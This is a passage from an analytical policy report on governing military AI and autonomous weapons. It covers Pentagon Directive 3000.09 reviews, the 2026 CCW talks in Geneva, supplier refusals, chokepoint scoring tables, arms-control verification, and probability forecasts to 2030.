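The last row shows the largest gap. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should cover software that picks targets and directs weapons, because such software can "select and engage" in exactly the directive's sense. Members of the House Armed Services Committee went partway with a bill that would extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting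 and Planning*. The wider definition would put AI targeting software like that used in Iran under senior review. It might also overwhelm the reviewers, since headquarters software changes constantly.

Frequent updates to drone software would also strain the reviewers. An approved weapon needs fresh approval if changes to its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what officials approved. Suppose engineers retrain a self-targeting drone every four weeks, or 13 times a year, and one version in four needs fresh approval. About three versions a year would then go through two reviews each. If each review took two months and they ran one after another, the six reviews would fill the whole year, and troops at the front would always have an outdated version.

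The Pentagon could avoid this by approving a broad scope at the start, such as armored vehicles in any weather under any jamming. That would make the reviews manageable, but officials would be approving use in conditions that nobody had tested. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since asked to be told when that happens, in a provision listed in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

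Outsiders have little evidence of how the procedure works in practice. In late 2023, DefenseScoop's *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (2023) noted that the Pentagon had not confirmed whether any system had gone through the review since the January revision. That could mean that no program had wanted such a weapon, that program managers had designed around the rule, or that the reviews were secret. A low count of approvals would not prove that the rule had failed, because the rule may have led managers to keep a pilot in control instead of seeking approval.

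### The update due in September

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive, and required a review every year after that. Tan wrote in late July that the update was still pending. No reliable public report shows whether the Pentagon has issued it, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

Senator Gallego (2026) objected to the haste because of the risks to the United States. In a June letter to the Pentagon, he asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. He warned that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country if an accident happened there. To bring that about, an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident.

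A Senate committee approved its own rules on military AI and autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described their path to final passage as uncertain and reported that the House version mostly tells the Pentagon to consider similar issues when it updates the directive. A law would be much harder to undo than a directive, which a defense secretary can rewrite or waive.

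The Pentagon has meanwhile been building the organization that would use such weapons. On September 30 Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It should reach an initial capability by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026). Creating a unified command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not act. The command could build on the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had a budget of $225 million when it began in late 2025. The fiscal year 2027 request for the group was about $54 billion, according to CSIS.

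In its October audit, GAO found that Pentagon projects with AI capabilities do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects GAO surveyed included weapons with target recognition. Checking that program offices follow Directive 3000.09 would therefore matter more than updating it.

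### Lawyers who review weapons

Legal review is the only one of these checks already required by a treaty, the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Lawyers mainly ask whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, causes needless suffering, or is banned by a treaty.

Whether an artillery shell is lawful depends mostly on its design, but for a drone that picks its own targets, the answer depends much more on where and when a commander sends it. Software that reliably finds tanks in an empty desert might be unlawful to use over a town where it mistakes propane tanks for armored vehicles. A careful lawyer would therefore approve the drone only for certain targets, places and hours. Setting those limits requires error rates from testing, so a legal review based on poor testing will be unreliable.

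On paper, the Pentagon's directive requires more than the protocol. It calls for a preliminary legal review before development, a complete one before fielding, and another when a program plans to modify an autonomous weapon.

Russia is a party to the protocol, so it should have reviewed the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but nobody outside its government knows whether it did. Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and no outside body can overrule the result. The obligation restrains governments that already want to follow it, which is still useful because their lawyers can stop or narrow a program that its managers like.

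### One week in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 member states, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). They make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026.

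The review conference of November 16 to 20 was the best opportunity to begin negotiating a treaty. In October a group of seven countries had asked for a draft within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who would chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to a tally by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If all 98 were members of the convention, they made up about three-quarters of its membership.

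*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the mandate through the closing sessions, after Russia had blocked the agenda on the opening day. Løvold favors a treaty, but the successive drafts are specific enough that readers who don't share that view can judge them.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
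| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly restate existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The majority gave way at each step to keep Russia and the United States on board. Russia's chief delegate reportedly lacked instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. In the end the conference let the expert group keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a report on a Japanese news site. Any member can also block that recommendation.

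A state that agrees to "negotiate" a treaty and then refuses to finish one can be blamed for breaking a promise, but agreeing to "elaborate" an instrument commits a state to very little.

States that want a treaty could write one in a forum where Russia has no veto. Campaigners did this with anti-personnel mines after earlier talks under the CCW disappointed them, and most countries joined the resulting 1997 ban. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbors of Russia, decided to leave because they feared an attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons that the main users did not join would probably follow a similar course. It could make the weapons disreputable and discourage suppliers in its member states, but it would be weakest among countries that expected to face such weapons in war.

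### The General Assembly and REAIM

Large majorities in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, want rules on autonomous weapons. The Assembly passed its first resolution on them in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and 163 countries supported the latest one on October 29, 2026. These resolutions are not binding, and the totals matter less than the change in the vote of the United States, which supported the 2023 text but opposed its successor in 2025.

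Major-power support has also declined at the REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain. The summits aim lower than the Geneva talks, since participants endorse principles instead of accepting obligations, and they cover headquarters software as well as weapons. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023, and both the United States and China endorsed its call to action. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries backed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of about 85 participating countries signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

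The summits have probably helped officials from smaller countries learn what to ask about testing and human control. They have weakened over time as a restraint on the states with the most military AI, even though signing requires almost nothing of a state.

### Does restraint only shift the work to others?

Both American supplier cases suggest that when one firm leaves, another takes its place. Palantir replaced Google, and several firms were ready to replace Anthropic. The new firm may also be less careful than the old one, and a supplier that has left can no longer warn users about its product's weaknesses. The same reasoning applies between countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that some senior American officials have said the United States may have to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

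Refusing can be justified even if it does not stop the work. An engineer who thinks a use is wrong has a reason not to do it even if a colleague will. A refusal can also tell others about a technology's limits. If a model's maker says it is too unreliable to control a weapon, a comparable model is no more reliable because another supplier is willing to sell it. The Anthropic dispute also brought an obscure directive into public debate. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the policy as central to an argument in Washington, and both chambers of Congress have since drafted language on it. The dispute probably contributed to this, though nobody can show how much.

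A supplier's refusal also delays the military, and for how long depends on its timing. Anthropic's refusal mattered because it was the only firm with clearance and removing its model would take months. The next firm to refuse would face a Pentagon with eight suppliers and a policy of ending contracts with firms that repeatedly set limits. A company that wants to restrict the use of its model therefore does best to write the limits into its first contract, before the military has alternatives. Anthropic tried to keep its limits when the Pentagon already had reason to look for replacements.

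The argument that restraint between countries is futile is weaker than it sounds, since an army doesn't need self-targeting attack drones merely because its enemy has them. American attack drones of this kind would not shoot down Russian ones. Interceptors and guns do that, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already exempts automatic defenses against incoming weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them and they protect bases, vehicles or ships. By moving slowly on self-targeting attack drones, the United States gives up the ability to strike through heavy jamming without a pilot, but terminal guidance and fiber-optic cables provide much of that ability while a person still picks the target.

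## Which bottlenecks could support governance by 2030

When Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon hired other firms. When Western governments stopped selling small AI computers to Russia, traders in other countries supplied them. Both parts mattered to the buyer, but the buyer could get them elsewhere. A government that hopes to restrain military AI by withholding something is relying on an argument with five premises:

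1. The part really limits the capability.
2. Few parties hold it.
3. Outsiders can see who has it and what they do with it.
4. Getting round a cutoff takes a long time.
5. The holder is willing to cut off the supply.

If each of the five premises independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, all five would be true only 33 percent of the time. The premises are not really independent, since a part with few holders is usually slow to replace. But a part can satisfy four of them easily and still be useless for control because it fails the fifth.

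### Objections to the premises

A cutoff may stop the best version of a weapon but leave a crude version that is good enough, such as Russia's Molniya drone, or a substitute, such as fiber-optic cable. This is a strong objection to relying on cutoffs for cheap drones, but a much weaker one for stealth aircraft, because a crude stealth aircraft is hardly worth having.

Even when few companies make a component, many may sell it, as with Nvidia's Jetson computers. Relying on a single supplier also worries customers, who start looking for alternatives, as Skydio did after China cut off its battery supply.

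Outsiders may see an object without learning what it does. In a reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Colin Kahl writes that the same AI software may sit on civilian and military networks, and that a drone with AI looks much like one without it. Kahl and the others who replied are members of an unofficial US–China dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

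Engineers get better at working around cutoffs, and AI coding agents should help them adapt software to a substitute chip faster. The delay from a cutoff is also temporary, so it mostly helps a government that has plans for the extra time, such as building defenses or finishing a treaty.

The objection to the last premise seems to me the most serious, because the party that could cut off a supply usually earns money from it. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces how quickly the US commitment to controls weakened. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a broad framework for controlling AI chips and models, and within four months it announced plans to withdraw the framework. That December the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in exchange for a share of the revenue.

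### Scoring the parts

The table scores each part from 0 to 3 on how much controlling it would help with four aims. A 0 means almost no help, and a 1 means a nuisance to the other side. A 2 means a delay of a year or more, or a serious loss of quality. A 3 means that a determined force could not get around the control for many years or, for a government's own forces, could not get around it without that government's consent.

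Each score is for the case where the best-placed holder acts, such as China for magnets or SpaceX for satellite internet. The first column of numbers shows how hard it is for a rich army at peace to acquire the part, from 0 (an afternoon) to 3 (many years, even with plenty of money). All the scores are judgments, and a reasonable reader could change many of them by a point.

| Part | Hard to acquire | Keep from armed groups | Slow a rival state | Restrain own forces | Verify an agreement |
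|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free vision models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier models | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Small onboard computers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Data-center chips | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Battlefield data | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Systems integration | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Satellite internet | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Testing | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Doctrine and authority to strike | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
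| Trained people | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Magnets and batteries | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Production of small drones | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No part of military AI capability scores 3 for armed groups, rival states or verification. Fissile material would score 3, so nuclear weapons are a misleading model for military AI. Data-center chips score 0 for armed groups because these groups can use models that others have trained. Magnets and batteries score 2, but China controls their supply, so Western governments can't use this bottleneck against Beijing.

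Testing and doctrine score 3 for a government's own forces because a government can order its army to test a weapon or ask permission before firing, though it can also cancel the order.

### Are the hardest parts also the hardest to control?

An outsider could act on three of the four aims: armed groups, rival states and verification. Each part's outsider score is the sum of its scores on those three aims, with a maximum of 9.

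| Difficulty of acquiring | Parts | Average outsider score (out of 9) | Average score for own forces (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Data, integration, doctrine | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | Six parts | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | Frontier models, onboard computers | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | Free vision models | 0 | 0 |

The three hardest parts to acquire are poor chokepoints because an army mostly develops them itself, through flying, debate and failure, and no supplier can cut it off. Even if all three outsider scores were a point too low, correcting them would raise their average only to 2.0, still below the middle groups.

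But the pattern does not hold at the easy end. Free vision models are the easiest part to acquire and are impossible to control. Across all twelve parts, the correlation between how hard a part is to acquire and how much outsiders can control it is about zero. The most usable chokepoints are moderately hard to acquire and must be bought repeatedly from a few sellers, such as data-center chips and satellite service.

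The last column is more encouraging for restraint. The parts of military AI capability that are hardest to acquire consist largely of a government's own orders, habits and approvals, so they also give it the most control over its own forces. A legislature that wants safer military AI will therefore usually achieve more by writing rules for its own army than by trying to cut off supplies to another country's.

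### Arms control for narrow uses

Verification scores lowest in the table, with 5 of a possible 36 points. There is disagreement about whether this rules out arms control.

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, think governments could regulate particular uses of AI, though they accept that a ban on all military AI is unworkable. They compare such a ban to nineteenth-century states agreeing on "no industrialization". Those states did regulate particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets and poison gas.

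In their account, success depends on how much states want a limit and whether they can keep it. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilizing it seems. To keep a limit, they need a clear rule, armed forces that can follow it, and a way to check on each other, and it helps if few states have to take part. Blinding lasers were easy to limit because armies did not need them. States have given up chemical weapons much more readily than nuclear weapons because chemical weapons are less useful, even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible.

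Rules also fail when they are badly drawn. Before the First World War, states had banned projectiles that released poison gas. Germany released the gas from canisters in its first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in 1915, which that ban did not cover.

Self-targeting attack drones are poor candidates by these standards. They are useful under jamming, many countries can build them, and governments still disagree about what counts as one. Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions is a better candidate, since few states have nuclear weapons and none gains much from letting AI decide whether to launch them. Lamberth and Scharre point out, however, that a rival could not observe whether a state was complying.

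They discuss four ways to check an agreement.

| What the other side checks | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The software | Inspectors examine a drone's code | A state can install new code after they leave |
| Physical features | A ban on all armed small drones, smart or not | It also bans weapons that armies already depend on |
| Behavior | Rules for how uncrewed ships act near other vessels | An update can change it, and much AI use is out of sight |
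| Computing | Limits on chips or large training runs | Small weapons models need very little of it |

Neither these methods nor any other instrument can yet show what an AI model will do in a way that experts on both sides would accept. Nuclear inspectors had the advantage of a physical measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons.

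Drones leave more physical evidence than a model on a server does, as the missing antenna and readable code in the Zaporizhzhia wreck showed. Investigators could therefore use wrecks to partly check a rule that every attack drone must let a person call off the strike. But a maker could fit a useless antenna or encrypt the code, a jammer could cut a genuine link, and the evidence would arrive only after an attack. Investigators would still have more evidence for judging compliance with this rule than with one about "meaningful" control.

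### AI as a category error

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that arms control depends on counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology that leaves nothing to count. The same model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign. They also expect China to cheat on any agreement while American courts hold American companies to it.

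Their first argument works against limits on AI as a whole, but not against narrow ones. Chemistry was also a general-purpose technology, and states still managed to define poison gas. Their second argument is harder to answer, because software makes cheating easy and the record of weaker regimes is poor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification and that states have notoriously violated it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows members to demand "challenge inspections" of one another, but none has ever taken place.

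Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny rivals advanced chips, chipmaking tools and skilled people instead of relying on treaties. They cite estimates that such chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years. Taken literally, this would leave 57 to 76 percent of today's leverage at the end of 2030. The estimate is rough, and they disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote most of the section containing it. They also admit that some restricted goods get past the controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that probably contained restricted Nvidia chips.

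Gupta and Reddie's criticism applies both to treaties based on computing power and to Dodge and Hochberg's alternative. They argue that American policy treats the amount of computing power behind a model as a measure of how dangerous it is. Ukraine's drones run models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on computers roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Gupta and Reddie also describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. A limit on large training runs would not cover a model trained on it.

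This criticism is right about drones. Controls on large computers still affect headquarters software, and they may affect drones indirectly, since a large model can label the footage used to train a small one. But the controls will weaken. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing needed to reach a given level of image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If that pace continued, a training job that takes 100 hours today would take about two and a half hours at the end of 2030.

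Gupta and Reddie would instead regulate systems of any size by their effects, using regularly updated tests for dangerous capabilities. These tests would catch the destroyer-finding model if someone submitted it for testing. A hostile government would not submit such a model, so the proposal suits export rules and domestic law better than treaties between rivals.

### How much checking is enough?

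Better monitoring would not settle how much verification is enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and no instrument could determine whether three inspections would suffice. The treaty that followed left out underground tests.

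Daley considers a deal under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs to each other. The size and power use of data centers would help with verification, but records of how a country uses its chips would also reveal how fast it could mobilize them. Each side would therefore limit what it showed while the other demanded more, and better analysis would make every record more revealing. Daley wants monitoring that proves compliance without revealing anything else, but admits that nobody knows whether it can withstand a hostile state.

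Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, and suggest starting with measures that build confidence without limiting anything. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, which supports their caution. A treaty on software looks unlikely for now if the two countries cannot keep one on objects that satellites can photograph.

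Kahl's list of modest steps is more promising. The United States and China could exchange their principles for testing military AI, announce exercises that involve drone swarms, and promise that a person will authorize any use of weapons when their ships and aircraft meet in peacetime. Neither side would have to reveal code. The promise about human control would be the most valuable and the easiest to fake. Sun Chenghao, another participant in the dialogue, warns that the person supervising such a system often gives only formal approval, with little opportunity to intervene.

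### Which American barriers to keep

The Pentagon wants an "AI-first" force and treats many of its own procedures as obstacles to building one. Steckler is known as a skeptic, but he agrees about some of them. He wants faster contracts, more money for small specialist firms and quicker abandonment of programs that fail. But he would modernize testing and oversight rather than remove them. He proposes hiring staff to test the military's own AI by trying to corrupt its training data and fool its sensors. He also wants minimum standards for how mature a system must be before the military buys it, and an anonymous way for soldiers to report systems that don't work.

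The Pentagon's best argument is that restraint is a greater disadvantage when the enemy does not share it. Lamberth and Scharre cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation of the laws of war by one side almost always led the other to violate them too, and that unilateral restraint was rare. A general could reasonably conclude that American caution will not make Russia cautious.

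That is a good argument against promising to give up a weapon in the hope that others will follow, but it doesn't apply well to testing, which helps a military even if nobody copies it. Steckler gives the example of the B-29 bomber, which went into production before testing was complete. The US lost more B-29s to engine trouble than to enemy fire. This happened during a total war, when the pressure for speed was as great as it has ever been.

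In the scores above, testing and doctrine are the only parts that score 3 for any aim. If the Pentagon removes those barriers, no supplier, treaty or export rule can replace them. Cutting a test office should therefore require stronger justification than cutting a purchasing form. Some approvals should still be removed, because a security review that keeps two databases apart for years can also cause deaths, as the missing link before the Minab strike may have done.

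### What changes in peace and in war

The Pentagon missed its deadlines for Replicator's thousands of drones, the first Drone Dominance deliveries, the July demonstrations of priority AI projects and the MARS database. This suggests that peacetime programs will often run late. Adding one to the successes and two to the attempts, a standard way to estimate a rate from a few cases, gives (0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or a 17 percent chance that the Pentagon will meet the next such deadline. Late programs attract more reporting than punctual ones, so the true figure is probably higher. LUCAS also shows that a small firm copying a proven design can move much faster.

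AI agents should make integration easier by 2030, especially in forces that give permission quickly. Better onboard chips will help less than their makers suggest. Lamberth and Scharre estimate that AI hardware's performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, which would roughly triple it by the end of 2030. At that rate, a cheap drone computer would not match today's H200 until about 2036. Steckler expects large uncrewed aircraft, which can carry more power and better sensors, to gain capable autonomy well before small expendable ones.

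A major war, such as one between the United States and China, would change the order of difficulty. The table uses the same 0 to 3 scale as before.

| Part | Now | End of 2030, at peace | After a year of major war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield data | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Systems integration | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Doctrine and authority to strike | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Testing | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained people | 2 | 2 | 2 |
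| Production of small drones | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Small onboard computers | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Magnets and batteries | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In peacetime, data becomes easier to acquire because large models do more of the labeling and more allies train on Ukrainian footage. Doctrine stays hard to acquire because armies can keep ignoring their failures. In a war, combat produces data and test results and gives armies reasons to change. Steckler expects political obstacles to fall first and bureaucratic ones soon after, as in 1942, when the US government set up a War Production Board within weeks of Pearl Harbor. Magnets and batteries would remain bottlenecks for longer because new factories take years to build.

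A smaller war may not bring such urgency. Steckler notes that during the Iraq war, mine-resistant vehicles arrived years late despite urgent requests, and that hundreds of Americans died as a result.

War would therefore make the home-grown parts easier to acquire and the imported ones harder. Outside suppliers would have the most power over an army when it most wanted to fight, and a supplier on the enemy's side would have no reason to hold back. But a government's control over its own forces would weaken, because rules about testing and permission are among the first that leaders relax.

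### Predictions to the end of 2030

These probabilities assume that the United States does not go to war with China or Russia.

| Prediction | By the end of | Probability | What would settle it | Early indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state other than Russia kills someone with a drone that chose its own ground target | 2028 | 80% | That government's admission, or a UN inquiry or two major news organizations working from wreckage or video | Ukraine adopts an approval procedure for such drones |
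| The Pentagon publishes a new or revised Directive 3000.09 that still requires senior approval for some autonomous weapons | 2027 | 60% | The published text | Wording in the annual defense bill |
| The Pentagon's test office has at least 89 civilian positions again | 2030 | 40% | GAO or budget documents | The budget request for fiscal year 2028 |
| An armed group kills someone with a drone that chose its own target | 2030 | 35% | A forensic report from a UN panel or a government, with evidence that others can check | Guidance modules in the wrecks of such groups' drones |
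| A binding treaty limiting autonomous weapons opens for signature in any forum | 2030 | 20% | The official text | Supporters call a separate conference |
| The United States and China announce a shared rule on military AI outside nuclear weapons | 2030 | 20% | A joint statement or matching national ones | Official talks that include military officers |
| The Pentagon has received 200,000 drones through Drone Dominance | 2027 | 15% | Its order tracker or an audit | More than 10,000 deliveries a month by mid-2027 |
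| Washington requires export licenses for Jetson-class computers for most countries | 2030 | 5% | The published rule | A draft rule that names such computers |

Twelve years of talks have not produced a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The same method of estimating from few cases gives about a 24 percent chance (4 ÷ 17) of a mandate in the next four years. A mandate would only start the treaty process, so the estimate for a treaty should be lower.

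JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States prefers voluntary norms, and any member can block a binding text. The Geneva talks have perhaps a 3 percent chance of producing a binding protocol by 2030. The rest of the 20 percent is the chance of a breakaway treaty. The mine ban treaty went from its founding conference to signature in about fourteen months, so supporters could wait for the Geneva talks to fail in 2028 and still finish a treaty by 2030.

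The armed-group estimate is the least certain. Free software and cheap computers are already good enough, but most groups face little jamming, so they can use pilots instead. Investigators would also need a recoverable wreck to show that software had chosen the target, so such an attack could go unproven.

The test office has a fair chance of recovering because Congress has already told the Pentagon to fund it adequately, and a new administration will take office in January 2029. The Drone Dominance figure is close to the rate at which the Pentagon has met past deadlines. New factories help, but deliveries must rise to more than four times their initial rate.

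A war with China might cut the chance that the Pentagon keeps senior approval for some autonomous weapons from 60 percent to 30, and the chance of a shared rule with China to almost nothing. The United States would be more likely to meet its drone target only if the war began after American factories had found sources of magnets and batteries outside China. If it began in 2027, China could cut off those parts before the new plants were ready.
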